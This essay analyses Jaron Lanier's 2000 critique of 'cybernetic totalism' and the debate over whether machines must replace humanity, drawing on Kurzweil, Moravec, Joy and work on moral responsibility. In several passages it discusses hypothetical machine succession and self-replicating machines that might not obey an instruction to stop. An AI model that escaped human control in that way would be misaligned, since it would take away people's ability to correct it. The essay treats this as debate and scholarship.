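# Jaron Lanier's Critique of "Cybernetic Totalism" (2000) and the Idea of an Inevitable Singularity

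## What technologists predicted about machine intelligence in 2000

At the end of the twentieth century, several prominent engineers and inventors expected machines to equal the human brain within twenty or thirty years and to overtake it soon after. Some of them called that moment the singularity and expected it to change life beyond recognition. They based these predictions mainly on the falling price of computing.

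Jaron Lanier accepted the trend but rejected the conclusion the forecasters drew from it. He was a computer scientist, musician and virtual reality pioneer who had founded VPL, an early company in the field. In 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, which worked on ways for people in distant places to meet in a shared simulated space. That autumn, in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he attacked the forecasts as part of an ideology.

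The outlook Lanier attacked combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that hardware will keep getting faster and cheaper, that intelligence will follow from the hardware, and that no human choice can prevent machine succession, the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant intelligence on Earth. The third, the inevitability claim, is much stronger than saying that succession is likely. Hardware could improve for decades without anyone producing a mind, and people who knew how to build a superior machine could still decide not to. Most people who argued about the subject in 2000 accepted only some of these claims.

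### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed the figure to two years. Strictly, then, Moore's law counts transistors per chip. In common use the name covers computing power per dollar, which grows for the same reason: smaller transistors switch faster, and more of them fit on a chip whose price stays about the same. The growth follows a simple formula:

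P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/T)

Here P0 is the computing power that a given sum buys today, t is the number of years from now, and T is the doubling time in years. Lanier took T to be about a year and a half and asked what a computer a million times faster than his own could do. Twenty doublings multiply speed by 1,048,576, so a millionfold gain would take about thirty years. Lanier reached the same figure, and thought such a machine might by then be a cheap consumer product.

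The date depends heavily on the doubling time, T. The same gain takes forty years if T is two years and twenty if T is one year. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought T was shrinking. He reported in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s.

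Errors about the size of the gap matter much less. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind and the best-known forecaster of the group, estimated that the computers of 1999 had about a millionth of the brain's complexity, and acknowledged that he might be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. A hundredfold error adds fewer than seven doublings, or less than seven years at his rate of one doubling a year. Forecasters with only a rough idea of what a brain does could therefore offer fairly narrow dates for matching it.

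Kurzweil said at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that Intel's chairman expected Moore's law to last another ten to twenty years, until the key parts of a transistor were a few atoms wide. Kurzweil's forecasts ran to 2099, so he needed a reason to expect computing power to keep growing after Moore's law ended.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that Moore's law was one instance of a wider law. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he plotted 49 calculating machines built between 1900 and 1998 by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points fell close to a straight line but curved slightly upwards, because the doubling time had dropped from three years to one over the century. Mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits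 had sustained the trend in turn, and Moore's law described only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by about 2020 and a sixth technology, perhaps chips built in three dimensions, to take over at once.

Kurzweil called the general principle the law of accelerating returns and first stated it as "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." He meant that the gaps between important events grow shorter as order increases, where order is information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a stock-picking program. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 1999 they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil later described this more plainly as positive feedback, in which the methods produced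 by one stage are used to create the next. He also applied the law to living things, since evolution took billions of years to produce the first cells and only millions to produce the later apes.

Kurzweil knew the standard objection that most exponential trends end, as when rabbits brought to Australia multiply until they run into predators or run short of food. He answered that an evolutionary process draws on two unlimited resources, its own accumulated order and the disorder around it. This is the weakest step in his argument. His chart is decent evidence that new technologies arrived in time to replace old ones on four occasions. That is a reason to expect a fifth replacement, but it does not establish a law that guarantees one.

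### From hardware to minds

Moravec did the most to predict a date for machine intelligence from computing speed. He began with the retina, because biologists understood it well enough to compare it with a computer program. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million regions of an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a computer running at over 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called this extrapolation risky but the best available. Personal computers in 1999 were a million times too slow, and he expected it to take two or three more decades of growth for them to reach that speed.

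Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce human-level machine intelligence in ten years. When no such programme came, he based his predictions on what ordinary laboratories could afford. In his book *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power by 2020 or 2030. For its successor, *Robot*, he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price of the machine to $1,000. He still arrived at a date of about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

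Moravec also argued that faster hardware would lead to the programs needed to use it. From 1960 to 1990, he observed, computers grew vastly cheaper, but artificial intelligence (AI) researchers spent the savings on more and smaller machines. The power available to any one program stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect, and progress stalled. When researchers' machines began to speed up after 1990, robots started driving across countries and ordinary computers started to recognise speech. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, concluded that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He thought no great theory was necessary. Evolution had built minds in small steps, and engineers could retrace them with robots of lizard-like ability by about 2010, followed by mouse-like and monkey-like ones.

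Moravec's main example was chess. In forty years, chess programs had gone from very weak to world champion, thanks to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. But searching more moves directly improves a chess program's play, and few other skills improve so directly with more computation. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, had held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. In an exchange about Moravec's 1998 paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware was supposed to set the pace of progress. He pointed out that if it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

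Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would require both fast computers and the right software, which he called "equally important." He proposed two ways to get the software: scan a human brain and copy its circuits, or train large simulated networks of neurons until they could read, then have them read everything. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing capacity by 2019 and that of a thousand brains by 2029, when machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them. By 2099, no clear line would divide humans from computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated matching the brain's processing power and creating the software as separate problems, but still made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for superhuman AI by about 2033.

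Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in this sense. In a 1993 paper he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Singularitarians, who expect the singularity and think people should work towards it or prepare for it, had organised by 2000. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

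In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. He expected them, with the help of AI, to bring abundance and cure most diseases, but he also warned that runaway copies might destroy all life.

### Bill Joy and his critics

Until the spring of 2000, mostly enthusiasts discussed these predictions. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, then published a long article in the April issue of *Wired*, a magazine that had championed digital technology for years. Markoff (2000) covered the article as news on 13 March, presenting Joy as an unlikely prophet who had departed from his industry's optimism.

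Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, accepted the forecast. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to end around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics persuaded him that it would hold for another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. He also estimated that the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers would likely come within twenty years.

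Joy's main fear was self-replication. A bomb goes off once, whereas a robot, an engineered germ or a molecular assembler could make more of itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, but Joy expected the new technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that compliance would be hard to verify, because companies were developing these technologies for sale and their civilian and military uses were hard to separate.

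Despite his gloom, Joy rejected the inevitability claim. He thought the last chance to take control was close but had not yet passed. Kurzweil leaned toward inevitability. He wrote of the "gradual, yet inevitable, emergence" of machines that would compete with the full range of human thought, and held that opponents of technology had no workable alternative. He thought the best outcome was for people to merge with their machines, a milder form of succession than Moravec's. In passages that Joy quoted, Moravec compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. But he also wrote there that governments could tax robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Vinge had made the most practical argument for inevitability. He argued that any advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country banning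 it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Joy also feared such an arms race, but he saw it as a reason to reach an agreement before the race began.

In April, John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Joy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They argued that Joy and the optimists both made the mistake of considering technology without society. They recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear reactor for every home, which seemed reasonable from the engineering trend alone. Then protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable as late as 1999, but within a year the companies behind them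 faced boycotts and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid added that a warning like Joy's can help prevent what it predicts, because people who hear it act on it.

They also doubted that machine intelligence was near. Futurists, they wrote, like to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. People learn to speak and think by living among other people, and robots had no social life to learn from.

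Brown and Duguid's examples weaken the inevitability claim because they show societies stopping or slowing technologies that looked certain to spread. They are less reassuring, because a reactor is large, expensive and easy for an inspector to find, and Joy argued that the new technologies would be none of those things. Brown and Duguid also didn't say who would slow the new technologies, or what would prompt them to act before an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

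Joy mentioned briefly that he had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and so suspected that the future would turn out worse than its promoters imagined. Bad software added to his fears, but Lanier, writing a few months later, took it as a reason to think that machines would not take over at all.

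## Lanier's essay: six beliefs, and the argument about responsibility

Lanier published *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay of about 9,000 words, on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman invited scientists and writers to publish essays and answer one another. Edge's current copy is dated 10 November 2000, but the text was online at least six weeks earlier. On 29 September, Leitl (2000) pasted it into a mailing list post titled *Lanier's losing his edge?* and complained that Edge had spread it over fourteen pages.

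Lanier took parts of the essay from two earlier ones, one in *CIO Magazine* and one, in German, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The newspaper was running a series by writers from the Edge circle, which Schirrmacher (2000) had announced in May in *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*. *Wired*, which had printed Joy's article in April, ran a version of Lanier's essay in December. That version was subtitled "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", according to a reading group's notes in *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

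Lanier coined the term "cybernetic totalism" because the outlook he wanted to attack had no accepted name. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had used "cybernetic" to compare steering a ship with the working of feedback devices such as the thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating to correct it. Lanier admired the comparison and did not object to people occasionally viewing a brain or a culture as an information system. "Totalism" refers to what he did object to, treating one great metaphor as the only metaphor. Harvey Blume, reviewing the essay for The American Prospect, thought this was its most distinctive point and complained that other readers had passed over it to argue about practical matters.

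The essay was half a manifesto because Lanier attacked a set of beliefs about computers but still enjoyed working with them. The missing half would have described the people who used computers to make things and to reach one another, and who had no interest in being replaced. In *Artificial Stupidity*, an interview with Cave from the following months, he cited the music-sharing service Napster and the open-source software movement as examples.

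### The six beliefs

Lanier called his list partial and said that the people he had in mind did not all think alike. In slightly plainer words than his, they believed:

1. The best and deepest way to understand anything real is as a pattern of information.
2. A person is such a pattern and nothing more.
3. Subjective experience either does not exist or is an unimportant side effect.
4. What Darwin described in biology, or something like it, is also the best description of all creativity and culture.
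5. Moore's law will accelerate the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that life and matter become as easy to change as software is supposed to be. Computers will soon overwhelm everything else, people included, perhaps in about 2020. After that, being human will be impossible or very different from anything we can now know.

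Later versions of the essay state the fifth belief more strongly. The *Wired* version and the *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* that Kurzweil's website published in July 2001 both describe Moore's law as accelerating information systems "inexorably", a word missing from the Edge copy.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world or of history. He thought it followed from an understanding of the world that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had expressed more sharply than anyone, and he wondered why neither of them talked about nanorobots taking over the planet. He never set out the derivation in one place, but his comments contain the steps. If a person is a pattern of information, a good enough computer could hold the same pattern or a better one. The third belief answers the objection that the machine would lack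 an inner life. The fourth explains where its software would come from, since evolution produces designs without a designer, and the fifth implies that this will happen soon.

The sixth belief depends less on the other five than Lanier suggested. Kurzweil, its most prominent believer, sided with Lanier on the third in his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*. This was consistent, because a machine might displace people whether or not it felt anything. The sixth belief requires machines that can do the intelligent work brains do, some way of getting the programs, and enough speed to make it happen soon. It doesn't require information to be the *best* way to understand reality, or evolution to be the source of the software, since Kurzweil also hoped to copy the brain's circuits. The 2007 reading group also asked whether anyone needed all five beliefs to reach the sixth.

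A person could also accept the first four beliefs without the rest, as Lanier recognized. He thought that if a flaw in the forecasters' reasoning let Dawkins and Dennett avoid the eschatology, it was probably that the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones. He asked readers to judge that point separately from his views on the first five beliefs. His attack on the first four therefore cannot refute machine succession. At most, it explains why the idea appealed so strongly to people who already thought of themselves as information.

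### Information, Turing's test and the circle of empathy

Lanier began his case against the first belief by describing why people enjoy holding it. He recalled that people working on computer graphics in the 1970s felt they had already made every possible image, since any picture was just another arrangement of the same bits. He thought a similar thrill led people to explain culture as a contest of "memes", ideas that compete for space in human minds somewhat as viruses compete for bodies, and to lose interest in what any particular culture contained. He also pointed to a motive he called "campus imperialism", the wish to outrank other departments by holding the theory that contains all the others.

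Lanier's counter-argument comes from engineering. In theory, computers do exactly what their programs specify, but real ones break for reasons that engineers cannot always find. They are also hard to improve, partly because of lock-in, the persistence of old software that too much else depends on. Someone who has modelled a thing on a computer may therefore understand neither the thing nor the computer. This is a useful caution for forecasters, but it does not refute the first belief, just as bridge collapses do not show that mechanics is the wrong way to think about steel.

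Lanier added that Martians might be unable to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because both turn electricity into heat and it takes some knowledge of human customs to see that one of them is computing. He took the argument no further and admitted that such disputes are largely matters of taste and faith. If he is right, the second belief has a problem, because it explains people as computation while computation depends on people to recognise it.

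On the second belief, Lanier's main target was AI. The forecasts required a program clever enough to design its successors, and he saw no evidence that humans could write one. Enthusiasts therefore hoped that computers would become smart by themselves. Lanier traced this hope to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Lanier read Turing as claiming that a machine that fooled the judge had earned the moral and intellectual status of a person. Turing offered the test only as a replacement for the vague question of whether machines can think, and said nothing about moral status.

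Lanier objects that a judge in the Turing test may fail to tell the machine from the person either because the machine has become more like a person or because the person has become less like one. *Agents of Alienation*, his earlier essay against software "agents" meant to learn a user's tastes and act on them, described this as a problem of measurement. The human is the most flexible part of the experiment at the start, and if the gap between human and machine then closes, the result alone can't show which of them changed.

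Lanier thought people were failing small versions of the Turing test every day. In one example, Americans took out loans they did not need because the programs that calculated credit ratings gave higher ratings to people with a record of borrowing. They kept trusting the ratings during a wave of personal bankruptcies, which came at a time of prosperity and very low unemployment. His other examples came from Microsoft's office programs. He told Cave that when he wanted to abbreviate "tele-immersion" to "tele-i", Word kept capitalising the "i".

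The measurement problem is real for a single test with a single judge, but experimenters can get round it. They can check whether the judges have become worse at telling people from machines they used to recognise, or give the machine a task that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, such as winning a game of chess. The credit example is weaker. A borrower who takes out a needless loan to raise his credit score has noticed that the scoring program is crude and is exploiting that, not mistaking the program for a mind. It is worrying that people will rearrange their finances around a crude program that has power over them, but they would do it even if nobody had ever heard of AI.

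Lanier wrote that a more careful reading of his argument was that disbelief in AI has a practical advantage, because believers are more willing to put up with bad software. His case therefore did not rest entirely on AI being impossible, but it did assume that belief in AI had caused the bad software. He told Cave that developers added the guessing features because they had absorbed the idea of autonomous computers, not because they thought customers wanted them. He gave no evidence from inside Microsoft, and a company could easily add an irritating feature for more ordinary reasons.

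Lanier had long arguments with Dennett about the third belief. By Lanier's account, Dennett would say that experience is an illusion that arises because one part of the human machine has to model the rest, and Lanier would answer that an illusion is itself an experience. In the earlier essay, Lanier had written that even if scientists could one day measure and control every tiny thought and feeling in a brain, experience would still be left over. This is a good answer to anyone who denies experience outright, but it doesn't help us decide which things have it.

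Lanier proposed the "circle of empathy" to deal with that question. Each person draws an imaginary circle around the things that deserve empathy, respect and rights as approximate equals, and leaves out the things that matter less. Everyone has to draw the line somewhere, but he thought no proof could settle where, so the choice always involves some faith. He kept computers outside the circle for reasons he described as pragmatic, aesthetic and political, and he said this position was unpopular, even resented, among his colleagues.

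Lanier wrote a good deal about the harm of wrongly including machines in the circle of empathy, chiefly that people come to think less of themselves, but he did not consider the harm of wrongly excluding one. If a computer could suffer, that mistake would matter too, and a choice based on consequences should weigh both harms.

Lanier also offered a psychological explanation of the belief in machine minds, but he got the dates wrong. He wrote that Turing argued passionately for machine sentience in the last, tragic period of his life, while undergoing a hormone treatment intended to reverse his homosexuality, and wondered whether Turing was escaping from sexuality and death by becoming a computer. But the treatment cannot explain "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper that contains the test, because Turing published it in October 1950. He was convicted and given the hormone treatment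 in 1952, and he died in 1954. Lanier had made the same mistake in the essay on agents. None of his other arguments depends on this explanation.

### Darwin as programmer

Lanier thought that totalists were counting on evolution to produce intelligent programs if people could not write them. On this view, evolution produced clever animals without a programmer, so perhaps programs that varied and competed would produce clever programs. Lanier said that he was no creationist and that natural evolution was enough to account for people, but he doubted that evolution would work as a way of writing software.

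Lanier argued that evolution is brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategy. Because it proceeds by small changes, each of which has to survive, it tends to get stuck on a design that is better than similar designs but worse than a very different one. In his example, it made marvellous feet and fins but never the wheel, which people invented. The wheel is a weak example, since many bacteria swim by turning a filament with a rotary motor. Lanier allowed that human hands may simply have had access to different inventions than DNA did. He thought only that it was too early to be sure that rational thought works by variation and selection, as several theories of the brain then held.

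Lanier's better evidence was the record of attempts to evolve software. Researchers had been trying for over a decade, and Lanier had enjoyed taking part. They had produced some impressive isolated results, but nothing that improved software in general.

Some of his colleagues also saw a direction in evolution. The computer scientist Danny Hillis thought that people have more of some quality, perhaps complexity or organisation, than single cells do, and that a future creature might have more of it than people. Lanier leaned towards the view of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that if evolution has any direction it is towards variety, and that humans only imagine it was leading to them. Lanier added that people would be poor judges of a superior species, and suggested that anyone who expected its arrival to be obvious should listen to the owners at a dog show.

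Lanier was most bothered by an attitude he saw in many AI practitioners, who hoped for programs that would work without anyone understanding how. Earlier researchers had tried to understand how people represent the world and reason about it, but he thought that after decades of failure the field had given up without admitting it. Craftsmen can make useful things without understanding why they work, but the Enlightenment had also promised understanding, and Lanier asked whether his colleagues were ready to abandon that promise.

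This last complaint applies more widely than the rest of Lanier's case against the fourth belief. His arguments about feet and wheels count only against using evolution to write programs, not against Kurzweil's other proposals, to copy a brain or to train large networks of simulated neurons. But a trained network, like an evolved program, may work for reasons its engineer does not know. Lanier mentioned networks only briefly, in his reply to the fifth belief, where he argued that software does not improve just because hardware does.

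### The comparison with Marxism

Lanier thought these ideas might catch on as widely as those of Freud or Marx, or more so. He wrote that Marxism's greatest crime was its claim to be the only complete path to understanding life, more than the fact that much of it was false. In *Agents of Alienation*, he had said that communism acknowledged no human experience beyond its own ideas, and so tried to destroy spirituality, sentimentality and tradition. He also thought Marxists and totalists shared a belief in what he called "historical predestination", the doctrine that history has a fixed destination whatever anyone does, though Marxists expected communism and the totalists expected superior machines.

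Marx's followers had to win power before they could apply his theory, but Lanier worried that believers in cybernetic totalism already had a kind of power because they wrote the programs everyone else used. They could build their idea of what a person is into that software, and users who had never heard of the theory would have to live by it. He told Cave that a designer who expects computers to become independent beings will design for that goal instead of for the user, and that programmers needed something like the Hippocratic oath. A doctor would be wrong to sacrifice a patient to the medicine of the future. In *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) wrote that he first objected to the computer metaphor as naive philosophy and then became convinced that it was making present-day software worse.

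Lanier's comparison with Marxism is out of proportion to the harms he could point to in 2000. He warned of suffering for millions, but his examples were credit scores and automatic capitalization. Blume, a sympathetic reader, noticed this mismatch and thought only Lanier's fears about genetic engineering were serious enough to match the warning. Blume also observed that although Dennett might be the movement's closest equivalent to Marx, it had no equivalent to Lenin.

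Someone could also fit one part of the charge without fitting the other. A forecaster could predict superior machines from the price of computing and the size of the retina, as Moravec did, without a theory of everything. Joy accepted the forecast but rejected the idea that the outcome was predestined. The charge fits Kurzweil best, since he put evolution and technology under a single law and called the emergence of the machines inevitable. But he did not share the dismissal of experience that Lanier found most offensive.

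### The responsibility argument

Lanier agreed with the people he was attacking that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes. He differed, he wrote, in believing that "whatever happens will be the responsibility of individual people who do specific things." The argument takes up only a few sentences of the essay. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Machines do what they do because particular people design them, sell them, switch them on and choose to obey them.
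2. People are responsible for what they bring about through such choices.
3. Anyone who treats a technology as autonomous credits those choices to the machine, or to history.
4. People who think this way stop making some of the choices and leave them to the machine.
5. The machine then seems to run things, just as they expected.

The first two premises lead to the conclusion that if machines ever replace humanity, identifiable people will have done it. The other three lead to the claim that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy." Lanier went further and wrote that there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility. This is too strong, because people can be fully responsible for something they no longer control. A man who drops a match in a dry forest is responsible for the fire even if no one can put it out.

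Lanier did not separate responsibility from control when he discussed nanobots, the molecule-sized machines that Drexler forecast. He thought nanobots would probably either run old software such as Linux, evolve as slowly as natural organisms and so do little for millions of years, or soon do new things but depend on humans. He concluded that humans would be in control in every case.

The list omits nanobots that soon do new things and do *not* depend on humans, the case that frightened people. Lanier excluded it because he thought nobody could get the software to work. Even if he was right, not all the cases he kept are safe. Something can cause a disaster by copying itself, as Joy feared, without being clever or improving. Lanier noted elsewhere in the essay that germs quickly evolve resistance to antibiotics. Germs are natural nanobots in his sense, and humans do not control them very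 well. A replicator running bad software might be worse, because nobody could be sure that an instruction to stop would work.

### The rich and the rest

Lanier himself feared what people would do to each other. He argued that information technology had made capitalism more efficient, so people could make in months a fortune that had once taken decades. Because they also lived at least as long as before, anyone good at getting rich had time to get much richer than an equally talented person in an earlier generation. Even if everybody gained, the gap between the richest and everyone else would widen.

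In 2000 the rich and everyone else still had the same sort of body, but biotechnology might change that. Wealthy parents could alter their children's genes to make them more intelligent, more beautiful or happier, or perhaps more empathetic, but only towards people like themselves. The very richest might become nearly immortal. Lanier asked whether the two groups would still be recognisable as one species by the middle of the twenty-first century.

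Lanier thought the spread of near-immortality would depend on the quality of software. A biologist may be able to rewrite DNA in almost any way, but designing a particular change and checking it for side effects is the same kind of problem as writing a large program that does not crash. If software became very good, near-immortality would be cheap, but so would the engineered plagues that Joy feared, and there would not be room for everyone. If software stayed bad, only a few people could afford to live so long, and the world could absorb them. Lanier found it ironic that bad software was humanity's best insurance against catastrophe but might also let the fantasies of the super-rich dominate the century.

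This fear is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Lanier thought people could approach reliability in software at great expense, which is why the rich could buy biological software good enough to keep them alive. But a rich company or a government could then spend as heavily on a machine intelligence program. High costs would delay that program and limit who could own it, but they would not rule it out. They might also stop a lone madman from engineering a plague, but they would not stop a state.

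Lanier also slipped into the language he had criticised when he wrote that the separation could become astonishing "if Moore's Law or something like it is running the show". Legislatures, insurers and companies decide who gets medical treatment, not Moore's law, so by his own argument they are responsible. He told Cave that he was an optimist and believed people could avoid the separation.

### How a belief in inevitability could come true

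A bank run is the usual example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause it to fail. Belief in machine succession could work the same way only if it led people to act in ways that made succession more likely.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen among builders. Suppose that a company would gain *b* from building a superior machine, and that the machine would do the company harm *h* no matter who built it. Let *q* be the company's estimate of the chance that someone else will build the machine if it holds back. Building is worth *b* − *h*. Holding back is worth −*qh*. The company does better to build if

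b > (1 − q) × h

Suppose the harm is 100 and the gain is 5. A company that thinks rivals are 90% likely to build the machine anyway should hold back, since (1 − 0.9) × 100 is 10, which is more than 5. At 99% the product falls to 1, and the company should build. At 100% it falls to zero, and any gain is reason enough to build. So the difference between thinking succession very likely and thinking it inevitable can decide what a company does. These expectations can also fulfil themselves, since every company will build if each is certain the others will, and none will if each trusts the others to hold back. Brown and Duguid's point that a warning can prevent what it predicts belongs to the second case.

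The calculation assumes that the companies know how to build the machine. Belief can remove a reason to hold back, but the companies would still need the software, which Lanier thought would stay missing. Dennett noticed a similar tension that autumn between calling the totalists hopelessly wrong and calling them dangerous because they might succeed, in a reply quoted in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000). The prophecy argument becomes stronger as a warning about machine succession the more Lanier turns out to be wrong about software.

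If Lanier was right about software, the prophecy can come true only in a smaller way, with users putting the machine in charge although it has become no cleverer. He had described how this happens in the essay on agents. People defer to a program because it is supposed to be smart, then begin to think of it as a person, and then to think of themselves as something like the program. They limit themselves to what it can represent, so that music becomes whatever fits MIDI, the standard code for electronic instruments. If the program also keeps a model of its users, they gradually come to behave in ways that fit the model.

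### Whether inevitability is an excuse

Builders who say that the machines are coming anyway are usually making an excuse. This excuse draws on the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*). Philosophers on most sides took the principle for granted until Frankfurt attacked it with a thought experiment in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969).

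Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. The handout on Frankfurt in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes a device in Jones's brain that would change his decision at the first sign of reluctance. Jones decides to perform the act for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would be if Black were not involved. Frankfurt explained this by pointing out that the conditions that made the act unavoidable did nothing to bring it about. He was disputing the claim that a lack of alternatives is enough by itself to excuse someone. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* stresses that coercion may still be an excuse.

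In this case, a company takes Jones's place and its rivals take Black's. The company builds the machine because it wants the money, and the rivals would have built it if the company had not. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the rivals' readiness does not excuse the company, because it is not why the company acted. The case is less clear if the company builds the machine because it expects its rivals to, since the rivals are then part of its reasons. Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else get there first is an example.

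But the company still has less of an excuse than Jones, who could not have decided differently. The inevitability claim covers only the outcome, so an engineer can refuse to work on a machine, even if a colleague takes the job the next morning. Even the old principle therefore doesn't excuse an engineer who takes part.

It is harder to say whether anyone would be responsible for the outcome. In *Responsibility for Omissions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) hold that people can be responsible for consequences that were inevitable for them. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen disagrees. *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes his principle that a person is responsible for a fact only if he was once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. An engineer who could never have prevented machine succession would be responsible for his work on the machines but, under this principle, not for the fact that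 they replaced humanity.

The excuse is strongest for people who merely fail to stop something. In a case discussed in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John sees a child in the water and decides not to attempt a rescue. Unknown to him, the child was about to drown and he could not have reached it in time. He does not seem responsible for failing to save the child, though he may well be responsible for deciding not to try. An official who decides not to oppose a dangerous technology is in John's position, and like John does not know whether trying would have worked. Philosophers still dispute how to reconcile the verdict about John with Frankfurt's. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out an argument that one of the two verdicts must be wrong, because small changes lead from John's case to Frankfurt-style cases with no principled place to draw a line between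 them.

A shorter reply to the excuse starts from Lanier's first premise. If superior machines can arrive only because people choose to build them, then people could prevent them by choosing not to, and the inevitability claim is false as it stands. Its defenders might answer that human greed and rivalry make those choices inevitable. But if that excuses the people who build the machines, it also excuses anyone else who acts from greed or rivalry, and few people would accept that.

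Lanier also made a psychological claim, that people who believe in inevitability behave less responsibly. This could be true or false whether or not inevitability is a valid moral excuse. Lanier reported no experiments and relied on his own observations. He had watched users of Apple's Newton, a handheld computer with agent features, awkwardly adjust their behavior to make the device look clever, and he had talked to hundreds of people after lectures.

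Believing that the singularity is inevitable could also lead people to act. The founders of the Singularity Institute started the organisation because they expected the singularity. Someone who thinks that the machines are certain to come, but that their effects are still undecided, has a strong reason to prepare. Passivity makes more sense for someone who thinks that the effects are settled too.

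## Why Lanier thought bad software would cancel fast hardware

Machine succession would require new software, and Lanier doubted that anyone would produce it soon. His reasons come mostly from his attack on the fifth belief, that Moore's law improves the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that software had hardly improved while hardware improved rapidly. He had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 he found investors placing their hopes in Linux, which he regarded as Unix with a new name and open source code.

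Lanier even suggested a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs grow slower and more bloated as hardware improves, until they use up the gain. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition and translation had got better and people had learned to run larger databases and networks. This was a bigger concession than he made it sound, because recognising speech and translating languages are much closer to what Moravec and Kurzweil were predicting than anything a word processor does.

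### Brittleness, old code and haste

Lanier's main explanation was brittleness, the tendency of software to fail completely after a small error or change that a living thing or physical structure would tolerate. One wrong character may stop a program from running at all, whereas a bridge with a loose bolt usually stands. Lanier told Cave that he had spent much of his twenties trying to make something without this weakness, and that he had been sure he could do it but failed.

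David Parnas, a software engineer, had described the underlying difference in 1985, when he argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the planned US missile defence system. The blog Wordyard (2007) explains his point with the volume knob on a radio. An analogue device behaves continuously, so an engineer who knows the radio's loudness at two settings can predict it at every setting in between. A digital system has a vast number of separate states, and testing two of them does not show what happens in the others.

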